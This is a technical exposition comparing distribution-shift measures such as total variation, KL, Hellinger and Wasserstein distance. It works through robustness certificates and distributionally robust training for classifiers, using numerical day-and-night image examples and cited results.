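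Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use this view to combine the two kinds of change. They measure the smallest share of probability that must move further than a tolerance ε to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that a ball of radius ρ under this measure contains exactly the distributions reachable by moving every unit of probability by up to ε and then moving a share ρ of it anywhere. Setting ε to 0 gives a TV ball, and setting ρ to 0 gives a W∞ ball.

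Suppose a camera darkens every image by 0.1 and also takes half its pictures at night. This combined shift has a TV of 1 and a W₁ of 4.1. With ε = 0.1, the measure that Aolaritei and colleagues use doesn't count the darkening, so it equals 0.4, the same as if only the share of night pictures had changed.

### Bounds between total variation and W₁

If no two inputs are further apart than D, the *diameter* of the input space, then

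W₁(P, Q) ≤ D · TV(P, Q)

Gibbs and Su prove this inequality by noting that the distance d(x, y) is 0 when x = y and at most D otherwise, so the average distance moved is at most D times the probability of moving. The two sides are equal for shift A, where 10 × 0.4 = 4.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) extends the bound to W_p ≤ D · TV^(1/p) and uses Pinsker's inequality to replace TV with KL divergence. For shift A, KL(Q‖P) is 0.51, so W₁ ≤ 5.1.

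The bound can be loose for images. The space of 32 × 32 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a Euclidean diameter of √3,072 ≈ 55, so a TV of 0.01 guarantees only that W₁ is at most 0.55. Adding 0.01 to every pixel value would move each image by the same distance.

The bound fails if the input space has infinite diameter. Gibbs and Su give an example from Richard Dudley in which P has all its probability at 0, while Q has probability 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0. TV is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, but W₁ is always 1. A very rare input can therefore keep W₁ large if it is far enough from the others.

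W₁ gives no general upper bound on TV, because W₁ can shrink to zero while TV stays at 1. If we darken every image by 0.01 instead of 0.1, W₁ falls to 0.01 but TV remains 1.

This can also happen when the supports overlap. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with the density 1 + sin(2πnx), which has n waves. As n grows, the waves get narrower but stay the same height. The excess probability in each crest only has to move to the neighbouring trough, so W₁ is 1/(2πn), which shrinks to zero. TV depends on the height of the waves, so it stays at 1/π ≈ 0.32.

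A reverse bound does exist on a finite set of inputs. If any two different inputs are at least d_min apart, then any probability mass that moves must travel at least d_min, so TV ≤ W₁/d_min. Digital images form a finite set, since each colour value usually has 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, d_min is 1/255 and the bound is TV ≤ 255 · W₁. But TV is at most 1, so the bound is vacuous once W₁ reaches 1/255, which is the distance between two images that differ by one level in one colour of one pixel.

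### Parallel lines and the order of strength

In Arjovsky and colleagues' example of two parallel line segments |θ| apart, the Wasserstein distance is |θ|. Sliding one segment sideways onto the other moves every point by |θ|, and no transport plan has a shorter average distance because every point on one segment is at least |θ| from every point on the other.

They also compute the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is always finite. It compares P and Q with their equal mixture M = (P + Q)/2:

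JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

When P and Q do not overlap, each has twice the density of M wherever its own density is nonzero, so both KL terms are log 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Measure | θ ≠ 0 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | the absolute value of θ | 0 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2 | 0 |
| KL, in either direction | infinite | 0 |

Of the measures in the table, only W₁ decreases as the segments get closer. Similarly, small improvements to an image generator lower W₁ even before the distribution of generated images overlaps with that of real ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that W₁ changes continuously with the generator's parameters whenever the generator's output does, and that Jensen–Shannon and KL divergence do not always do so.

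They also rank the measures by what it takes for a sequence of distributions Pₙ to converge to P. The ranking holds on *compact* spaces, such as the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1:

1. If KL divergence goes to zero in either direction, TV goes to zero too.
2. TV goes to zero exactly when Jensen–Shannon divergence does.
3. If TV goes to zero, W₁ goes to zero too.
4. W₁ goes to zero exactly when Pₙ *converges in distribution* to P, meaning that the mean of every bounded continuous function converges.

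Convergence in KL implies convergence in TV by Pinsker's inequality. On a compact space, convergence in TV implies convergence in W₁, because W₁ ≤ D · TV, where D is the space's finite diameter. Neither converse holds. If the share of foggy images in Pₙ shrinks to zero but P has none, TV goes to zero while KL(Pₙ‖P) stays infinite. If the parallel segments approach each other, W₁ goes to zero while TV stays at 1.

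The ranking concerns convergence, so we cannot use it to determine which of two particular shifts is larger. W₁ is the weakest measure on the list, but its value for shift A is ten times the TV distance.

### Properties cited in its favour

Panaretos and Zemel list several properties that make W_p a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. TV has all three properties, but KL divergence has only the first.

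Wasserstein distance also reflects how far apart two distributions are when they do not overlap. Yao and Zhang note that if two distributions each put all their probability at a single point, the Wasserstein distance between them equals the distance between the points. Kumar and colleagues cite this property as a reason to prefer Wasserstein distance for out-of-distribution data, but it supports that choice only if such data lie outside the support of P.

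Wasserstein distance has the same units as its ground distance, so an engineer can compare it with a camera's specifications. A W₁ of 0.1 on the darkness scale means that images became darker or lighter by 0.1 on average. Moving the night images from 10 to 1,000 raises the W₁ of shift A from 4 to 400 but does not change TV.

### Choosing the ground distance

All these properties depend on the choice of ground distance. Kuhn and colleagues allow a very general transport cost. It must be zero for probability that stays in place and meet a mild continuity condition, but it can be infinite for some moves. With such a cost, the result may no longer be symmetric or finite.

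Kumar and colleagues rule out changes of label by setting the ground distance between two labelled images to infinity if their labels differ, and to the distance between the images if the labels match. A transport plan that avoids infinite distances can then move a picture of a pedestrian only to another picture of a pedestrian. If pedestrians appear in 10% of images under P and 11% under Q, no such plan exists and the Wasserstein distance is infinite.

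A ground distance can be based on a single type of transformation. For colour changes, the distance between two images is the size of the smallest colour adjustment that turns one into the other, or infinite if none does. Two distributions of images with no overlap can therefore be infinitely far apart under a Wasserstein distance, as they are under KL divergence.

Even ordinary ground distances can give very different numbers. Take the two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions from before, whose means differ by 0.1 in every coordinate. Moving every point by 0.1 in every coordinate turns one into the other, and no plan can beat this because the average move must at least cover the change in the mean. W₁ is therefore the length of that move, and the length depends on the norm:

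- The largest-coordinate norm (ℓ∞) takes the biggest change in any coordinate, which is 0.1.
- The straight-line norm (ℓ2) takes the square root of the sum of squares, which is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes in all coordinates, which gives 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 307.

A Wasserstein ball of radius 1 contains this shift under the largest-coordinate norm but not under the other two norms. TV is 0.994 whichever norm is used.

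A different norm also changes the Lipschitz constant, and sometimes the two effects cancel. Consider two functions of the input, the average of all 3,072 coordinates and the first coordinate alone. The shift raises the mean of each by exactly 0.1. Duality gives these bounds:

| Ground distance | W₁ | Bound for the average of all coordinates | Bound for the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
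| ℓ2 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| ℓ1 | 307 | 0.1 | 307 |

The Lipschitz constant of the average falls from 1 under ℓ∞ to 1/√3,072 under ℓ2 and 1/3,072 under ℓ1, so the bound is exact under all three norms. The first coordinate has a constant of 1 under all three, so its bound grows with W₁ and reaches about 3,000 times the true change under ℓ1. For a model that relies on a few pixels, a guarantee against uniform brightening can therefore be tight under ℓ∞ but useless under ℓ1.

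## Guarantees over divergence balls

Distributions within a divergence ball differ mostly in how common each case is. The worst one makes the model's errors more common and its correct answers less common until the divergence reaches the radius. For every f-divergence, the worst error rate therefore depends only on the radius and the model's ordinary error rate.

### The worst error rate

Let r(x, y) be the density ratio of Q to P. The expected loss under Q is E_P[r·ℓ], so r acts as a weight on each case in P. The weights must average 1 under P, and a bound on the divergence E_P[f(r)] limits how much they can differ from 1.

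*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) shows that for the 0–1 loss, the adversary needs only two weights, one shared by all the cases the model gets wrong and one shared by all the cases it gets right. If the weights on the wrong cases differ, replacing them all with their average leaves the error rate under Q unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, because f is convex.

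Let ε be the error rate under P and q the error rate under Q. The two weights are then q/ε and (1 − q)/(1 − ε), and the worst error rate is the largest q that satisfies

ε · f(q/ε) + (1 − ε) · f((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ ρ

The left-hand side is the f-divergence between two coin flips, with probabilities q and ε of landing heads.

For total variation, it equals |q − ε|, so the worst error rate is ε + ρ, capped at 1. For KL divergence, it is

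kl(q‖ε) = q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

q has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. For a model with a 5% error rate and a radius of 0.1, q is about 17.3%. Cases the model gets wrong become 3.46 times as common, and cases it gets right become 0.87 times as common.

The same model gets these results for four balls:

| Ball | Worst error at radius 0.1 | Radius at which the bound reaches 100% |
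|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 15% | 0.95 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 17.3% | 3.00 |
| Chi-squared | 11.9% | 19 |
| Hellinger distance | 12.9% | 0.88 |

We cannot tell from these numbers which measure is best, because a radius of 0.1 describes a different set of distributions in each row. For a fairer comparison, we can give each ball the smallest radius that includes shift A, in which night images rise from 10% to 50%. The day and night model has a 9% error rate under P. Its guaranteed accuracy is 51% for total variation, 52% for KL divergence and Hellinger distance, and 53% for chi-squared divergence, while its actual accuracy after shift A is 75%. All four guarantees are pessimistic because each ball also contains distributions that give more weight to exactly the images the model gets wrong, whether they show day or night. If we choose the radii to include shift B instead, all four guarantees are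 vacuous.

The measures differ more when errors are rare. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, its worst-case error rate at a radius of 0.1 falls to 3.7% for KL divergence and 3.0% for Hellinger distance, but only to 10.1% for total variation. Total variation limits only how much probability moves, so the adversary can make a rare error about 100 times as common, whereas KL divergence penalizes such large ratios.

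If the model makes no errors under P, the KL guarantee is 0% error at every radius, because distributions in the KL ball only reweight inputs that P can produce. The total variation guarantee is still ρ, because that ball includes distributions with inputs that P never produces. No test can establish that a model never errs, however. After 1,000 tests without a mistake, the error rate under P could still be as high as 0.46% at 99% confidence, and the error rate within a KL radius of 0.1 could then reach 6.0%.

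The total variation bound can also extend a test result from synthetic data to real data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes audits that certify how often a model passes a yes/no test on data from a generator. If the total variation between the generated and real data is at most τ, the pass rates on the two differ by at most τ. The audit does not measure τ, so without separate evidence that bounds it, the certificate covers only the generated data.

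### Losses other than right and wrong

Many losses take more than two values, and then the adversary needs more than two weights. For KL divergence, the worst expected loss follows from a formula by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues review. It implies that, for every bounded function g,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(g)]

Now set g = ℓ/λ for some positive number λ and multiply both sides by λ. Every Q in the ball has a KL divergence of at most ρ, so its expected loss is at most λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. This holds for every λ, and the smallest of these bounds is exactly the worst expected loss:

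sup E_Q[ℓ] = inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

When the ball is small enough that the adversary cannot put all the probability on the largest losses, the worst distribution weights each case in proportion to exp(ℓ/λ). For the model with a 5% error rate and a radius of 0.1, the best λ is about 0.73. A wrong case then has about four times the weight of a right one, and the formula again gives a worst-case error rate of 17.3%.

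A similar result holds for distributions over models instead of data. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a distribution over models that has a low average loss and stays close to a reference distribution. With KL divergence, the solution reweights the reference in proportion to exp(−loss/λ), where λ is the regularization strength. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of f-divergences, the solution has the same support as the reference, whatever the training data. It therefore excludes any model outside the reference's support, just as a KL ball around a distribution of daytime images excludes any distribution that includes night images.

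For chi-squared divergence, a formula in Kuhn and colleagues' survey gives a simpler bound:

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + √( ρ · Var_P[ℓ] )

For total variation, the adversary moves probability ρ from the cases with the smallest losses to the largest possible loss. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst expected loss is therefore infinite at any positive radius. The KL bound can still be finite for such a loss, but only if very large losses are rare enough under P that the average of exp(ℓ/λ) is finite for some λ > 0.

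### The Hellinger certificate

Weber and colleagues derive a bound for Hellinger balls from the geometry of vectors. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and a known maximum M.

1. Represent P by the square root of its density, ψ_P = √p, and Q by ψ_Q = √q. Define the inner product of two functions as the integral of their product. Because a density integrates to 1, ψ_P and ψ_Q are vectors of length 1. Their inner product is 1 − H², which we can call c. It is the cosine of the angle between them.

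2. Turn the loss into a score, s = M − ℓ, so that higher is better. Let m be the mean of the score under P and V its variance. The mean is also an inner product, between ψ_P and s·ψ_P.

3. Arrange all the inner products among ψ_Q, ψ_P and s·ψ_P in a 3 × 3 table, called a *Gram matrix*. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the three vectors span, so it cannot be negative. Once c is fixed, the only unknown entry is x, the inner product of ψ_Q and s·ψ_P. The determinant is a quadratic in x, and solving it shows that x is at least c·m − √((1 − c²)·V).

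4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, x² is at most m times the mean score under Q. Dividing by m gives a lower limit on that mean score, as long as the lower limit on x is not negative.

5. Subtract the lower limit from M to return to the loss.

For every Q within a Hellinger distance ρ of P, the result is

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ M − ( c·m − √((1 − c²)·V) )² / m,  where c = 1 − ρ²

In the earlier example of a 5% error rate and a radius of 0.1, M = 1, m = 0.95, V = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and c = 0.99. The expression in brackets is 0.9405 − 0.0307 = 0.9098. Its square divided by 0.95 is 0.871, so accuracy is at least 87.1% and the error rate is at most 12.9%. The coin-flip formula gives the same number, so the bound is exact for error rates.

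The condition in step 4 limits the radius. For error rates, it becomes ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε, and the bound reaches 100% when the two sides are equal. The certificate therefore works at every radius where it could give a bound below 100%.

The bound rises with the variance of the loss, so a model with steadier losses gets a better guarantee. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.05 on every case. It has the same average loss as the model with a 5% error rate, but its bound at a radius of 0.1 is 0.069 instead of 0.129. Reweighting existing cases doesn't change this model's average loss, so the increase from 0.05 to 0.069 comes from new inputs. A Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 lets up to 2% of Q lie outside the support of P, where the loss could be 1. A total variation ball of the same radius allows 10%, and a KL ball allows none.

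### Certificates for large models

The certificate uses only the mean, the variance and the upper limit of the loss. Anyone with labelled samples from P can estimate the first two by running the model and scoring its answers, so the model can be a black box.

A finite test set adds some uncertainty, so Weber and colleagues use standard inequalities to find upper limits on the true mean and variance of the loss, and put these into the bound. They cannot draw the Hellinger ball around the sample itself, because every continuous distribution is at the maximum distance of 1 from a finite set of points. If a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 tests, using these limits raises its certificate at a radius of 0.1 from 12.9% to about 15.3%, at 99% confidence.

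They tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | Sort images into 1,000 classes | EfficientNet-B7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort images into 10 classes | DenseNet-121 |
| Yelp | Classify reviews | BERT |
| SNLI | Judge how two sentences are logically related | DeBERTa |

On all four, they obtained non-vacuous certificates for the error rate and for a smoother loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind at that scale. The scale is an advance, since earlier methods with stricter assumptions had been limited to small datasets and models. But "non-vacuous" is a weak standard here. With enough test data, any model with a 5% error rate gets a bound below 100% up to a Hellinger distance of almost 0.88, and at a distance of 0.5 the bound is already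 66%.

The same method covers the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Because the AUC compares one case from each class, shifts in the two classes can combine. If each class shifts by at most 0.1, the certificate must use a radius of about 0.14.

Label shifts allow a direct check of the certificate, because the Hellinger distance then depends only on the class frequencies. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random label shifts on CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out classes, removing them or adding new ones. They then compared the model's error after each shift with the certificate. The bounds held, but there was a clear gap between them and the measured errors, partly because random shifts are unlikely to include the worst one and partly because the certificate also covers other kinds of shift.

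The certified bound can be much higher than any error rate the shift could cause. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes, the model's error rate is 5%, and one class disappears. The Hellinger distance is 0.23, and the certificate guarantees only that the error rate is at most 27%. In the worst case, where the model made no mistakes on the missing class, its error rate would rise to 5.6%.

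Small changes to many input coordinates at once are a bigger problem. In the earlier example with two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, the Hellinger distance is 0.99, above the 0.88 limit for a model with a 5% error rate. Reducing the shift from 0.1 to 0.06 standard deviations per coordinate still leaves the error bound at almost 100%.

*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a similar limit for recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. It compares a Hellinger-based bound with one designed for a family of these networks. The tests shifted the inputs by a fixed amount or by random Gaussian amounts at each step. The Hellinger-based bound was much looser for small shifts and did not apply to larger ones. The specialized bound is tighter because it does not treat the network as a black box.

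### Why robust training can return the ordinary classifier

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a model to minimize its worst loss over an uncertainty set. Hu and colleagues prove that, for classification with an f-divergence ball, this favours the same classifiers as minimizing average loss, so DRO may not make a classifier any better at handling distribution shift.

This follows from the formulas above, because for every f-divergence ball, a higher error rate under P means a higher worst error rate, until the worst error rate reaches 100% and all models tie. Below that point, choosing a model or a training setting by its worst error rate gives the same answer as choosing by its error rate under P.

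Consider two models on the day and night images. Model 1 is perfect by day and guesses at night, while model 2 is equally good at both:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error by day | 0% | 6% |
| Error at night | 50% | 6% |
| Error under P (10% night) | 5% | 6% |
| Worst error in a KL ball of radius 0.51 | 38% | 41% |
| Error after shift A (50% night) | 25% | 6% |

The KL ball is just large enough to include shift A. Model 1 has the lower worst-case error rate over the ball, so DRO selects it, although model 2 does far better after shift A. The worst-case error rate doesn't depend on whether errors fall on day or night images, because the adversary can put more weight on model 2's errors as easily as on model 1's, even though model 2's are spread over day and night.

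Developers do not train on the 0–1 loss, because it jumps between two values and gives an optimizer no slope to follow. They use a smoother substitute, such as the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the right label. Hu and colleagues extend their result to this case in two ways. First, if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO with many common losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. Second, if the data and the model are limited and the model outputs a single number, any point where DRO training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle if it used a steeper loss.

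A steeper loss gives more weight to examples with large losses, including mislabelled examples and other outliers. DRO may therefore make a classifier more sensitive to bad data without making its error rate more robust. In regression, however, where the model predicts a number, developers often use the same loss for training and testing. The steeper loss can then make the model more robust, although outliers remain a danger.

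### Limiting the adversary to groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the 0–1 loss and partly to the adversary's freedom to weight every case separately. They restrict that freedom by having the developer sort the training data into groups, for example by label, place or time of collection, and assume that only the size of each group will change. All cases in a group then get the same weight. For a KL ball, this weight rises exponentially with the group's average loss.

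With day and night as the groups and a KL radius of 0.51, the adversary can raise the share of night images to 50% but cannot pick out particular images. The worst error rate is now 25% for model 1 and 6% for model 2, so DRO selects model 2. The guaranteed worst-case accuracy of the original day and night model rises from 52% to 75%, which equals its accuracy after shift A.

For chi-squared divergence and a moderate radius, the worst error rate has a simple form:

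worst error = ordinary error + √ρ × (standard deviation of the groups' error rates)

The original day and night model has error rates of 5% and 45% in groups that make up 90% and 10% of the data. Its average error is therefore 9%, and the standard deviation, weighted by group size, is 12 points. Shift A has a chi-squared divergence of 1.78, whose square root is 1.33, so the bound on the error is 9 + 1.33 × 12 = 25%. If a model has the same error rate in every group, its average error stays the same when the groups change size.

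Hu and colleagues compared the three kinds of training on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. The table below shows three of the results. Each cell shows the ordinary error rate, followed by the worst error rate when only the mix of classes can change.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO over all reweightings | DRO over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
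| Letter (images of letters) | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| Satimage (satellite images) | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |

On the letter dataset, training over groups lowered the worst error rate by 14 points but raised the ordinary error rate by 5. On the satellite images, it raised the ordinary error rate by 7 points with no benefit. DRO over all reweightings helped little on the first two datasets and raised both error rates on the third.

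The remedy also depends on choosing the right groups in advance. If the groups are day and night but nights become foggier, the cases within the night group change and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Randomized classifiers

Later work gets around the theorem without using groups. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies the average loss over the worst share α of cases, known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). This is the highest average loss an adversary can cause by making any case up to 1/α times as common. For an ordinary classifier with error rate ε, the worst error rate is ε/α, capped at 1. It rises with ε, so minimizing it again favours the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate.

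The argument applies to deterministic classifiers, which are either right or wrong on each case. A randomized classifier can be right on a case some of the time. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five are right on every case. Each model alone is wrong on all of its worst 10% of cases. If we pick one of the five at random for each prediction, no case has more than a 20% chance of error, so the error rate on the worst 10% of cases falls from 100% to 20%, while average accuracy remains 90%.

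"Boosted CVaR Classification" proves that a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error rate. It also introduces a training method that builds a set of models one at a time, giving more weight to cases that the earlier models got wrong. On four benchmark datasets, this method performed better on the worst cases than methods that train a single deterministic model.

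Randomizing spreads the errors more evenly without reducing their total number. This helps if the aim is to avoid failing the same group of people every time, but less if any single error is dangerous. It also helps only if the models make different mistakes. If all five fail on the same night images, choosing among them at random will still fail on those images.

Zhai and colleagues also note that large neural networks can often fit every training example perfectly. The average and worst training errors are then both zero, so DRO has no training errors to upweight, even if the network makes many errors on new data.

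## Guarantees over Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball contains distributions with inputs that P never produces, so a certificate over it has to limit how the model behaves on inputs near those in P. The most direct way is to limit how fast the loss can change. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + L · W₁(P, Q)

This bound was exact for the day and night model after shift A, but only because we assumed that its accuracy changes by at most 4 points per unit of darkness. For a deep network, researchers have to prove a value of L, and the values they can prove are usually so large that the bound is vacuous.

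### Lipschitz constants of deep networks

The 0–1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from 0 to 1 where the model's prediction changes from right to wrong. A Lipschitz certificate for the error rate therefore needs a continuous loss that is never below the 0–1 loss. One option, for a network that scores every label and predicts the one with the highest score, is a ramp loss. It is 1 if the right label is not ahead, and it falls linearly to 0 as the right label's lead grows to 1. If the lead can change by 10 per unit of distance, so can the ramp loss. A W₁ of 0.1 then allows the average loss to rise by 10 × 0.1 = 1, which makes the bound vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1.

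The usual way to bound L is layer by layer. Under the Euclidean norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and the constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is 2²⁰, or about a million. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the product is the loosest of the bounds it compares. Trying every combination of extreme slopes for the network's neurons gives a tighter bound, but the number of combinations doubles with each neuron and exceeds 10³⁰ for a network with 100 neurons.

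Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer that compute a convex function, whose minimum is easy to find. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easier.

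A developer can instead limit the Lipschitz constant during training. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) favours networks that are "Lipschitz by design", which generally have tighter bounds. It also notes that most deep networks have a finite constant, but that networks built on attention, such as the transformers used for language, are an exception.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows that limiting a model's Lipschitz constant can reduce its accuracy. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. At a W₁ of 0.1, that bound would allow the model's average output to change by up to 10²⁶³. The true constant could be much smaller, but a certificate can use only a proven bound.

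Gokavarapu and colleagues get their constants from neural network verifiers, programs that bound a network's behaviour layer by layer. This makes the certificate valid, but its usefulness depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are. L has to hold everywhere, so a single steep region can make it large. *Concave Certificates* points out that replacing L with the slope of the loss at the data points does not give a true upper bound, and that those slopes describe the worst loss accurately only as the radius shrinks to zero.

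### A price for moving each point

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) replaced the Lipschitz constant with an adversary who can move each input, subject to a transport cost. The cost c(x, x₀) of moving an input from x₀ to x is usually the squared distance between them. The uncertainty set contains every Q that a transport plan can reach at an average cost of at most ρ. With squared distance, this set is a W₂ ball of radius √ρ.

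Now charge the adversary a price γ per unit of cost. (γ stood for a coupling earlier, but here it is a number.) The *surrogate loss* at x₀ is the largest loss the adversary can cause there after subtracting what the move costs:

φ_γ(x₀) = sup over x of { ℓ(x) − γ · c(x, x₀) }

By this definition, ℓ(x) is at most φ_γ(x₀) + γ·c(x, x₀) for every pair of inputs. If we average both sides over the cheapest transport plan from P to Q, the left becomes the expected loss under Q, and the average cost on the right is at most ρ. So E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[φ_γ] + γρ. This works for any price, and the duality theorem shows that the best price gives the worst loss exactly:

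sup E_Q[ℓ] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ] }

The formula resembles the one for KL balls, where λ corresponds to γ. But E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] depends only on the losses on inputs from P, whereas φ_γ also depends on the losses on nearby inputs, including ones that P never produces.

Suppose the day and night model's error rate rises by 4 points per unit of darkness everywhere. An adversary who darkens an image by t raises the error rate by 0.04t and incurs a penalty of γt². The net gain is largest at t = 0.02/γ, where it equals 0.0004/γ. Shift A moves 40% of the images by 10, so its average squared distance is 40. For a W₂ ball with that squared radius, the tightest bound comes from γ ≈ 0.0032, and the worst error rate is 25 points above the original. Shift A raises the error rate by only 16 points. The bound is higher because the ball also contains the distribution in which every image is darker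 by 6.3, which raises the error rate by 6.3 × 4 ≈ 25 points.

For a neural network, finding the adversary's best input means maximizing ℓ(x) − γ·c(x, x₀), which may have many separate peaks. Sinha and colleagues observed that a large enough γ removes this difficulty if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. Squared distance curves upwards at the same rate everywhere, so subtracting enough of it from a smooth loss leaves a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. ReLU networks are not smooth, because their gradient jumps where a unit switches on, and finding the worst input for them is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues used a smoother unit, the ELU.

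The training method moves each example to the adversary's best position and then updates the model on the moved example. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The method fixes a penalty for moving examples, rather than the radius of the Wasserstein ball, and calculates the radius afterwards from how far the examples moved. A large penalty makes the problem easy to solve but keeps the moves short, so the method suits only small to moderate shifts.

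The certificate is γρ plus the average surrogate loss on the training data, plus an allowance for the finite sample. It bounds a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, not accuracy. A bound on cross-entropy also limits the error rate, because a model that picks the wrong label gives the right one a probability of at most one half, which makes its cross-entropy at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. A worst-case average cross-entropy of 0.1 would therefore guarantee an error rate of at most about 14.4%. But Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling allowance may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

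In their main image experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared their method with ordinary training and three kinds of *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from inputs altered to cause errors. All five models had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test digits. Under attack, the four robust methods did better than ordinary training. Their method resisted small attacks best but did worse than the other three robust methods against large ones.

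Sinha and colleagues also plotted the certificate against the worst test loss they could find, and the certificate stayed above it. But they left the allowance for sampling out of the plot, and the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training digits. On the other 2%, an uphill search may stop at a lower peak and underestimate the surrogate loss, so the calculated number isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

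### Later Wasserstein training and attacks

Wasserstein DRO became an active line of research, but most results for large networks measure how well a model resists known attacks rather than its worst-case loss over the ball.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) credits Ho-Nguyen and Wright with a simple description of the worst-case error rate. The adversary moves each correctly classified input to the nearest input that the model would get wrong, taking the shortest moves first, until the total distance reaches the limit. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right, and that 30 of these are 0.1 from an error, 30 are 0.5 away and 30 are 2 away. A W₁ limit of 0.1 per image allows a total distance of 10. Moving the first 30 images uses 3, and the remaining 7 is enough to move 14 of the images that are 0.5 away, so accuracy falls from 90% to 46%. If no image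 could move by more than 0.1, accuracy would fall only to 60%.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* measured this effect on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The table gives their average accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack had a limit for each image and when it had the same limit under W₂:

| Distance between images | Budget | Limit on each image | W₂ limit |
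|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 57.7% | 45.5% |
| Straight line (ℓ2) | 1/2 | 75.8% | 61.7% |

A stronger attack could lower these accuracies further, so they are upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy. The same paper gives a fast estimate of the lower bound, based on the slope of the loss. At the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the estimate exceeded some networks' accuracy under attack, so it isn't a certificate at that radius.

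Le and colleagues built stronger attacks by separating the search for nearby errors from the decision of how to divide the budget. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their method produced the lowest accuracy in most settings they tested. It still gives only a lower bound on the worst error rate, because the search may miss the nearest error.

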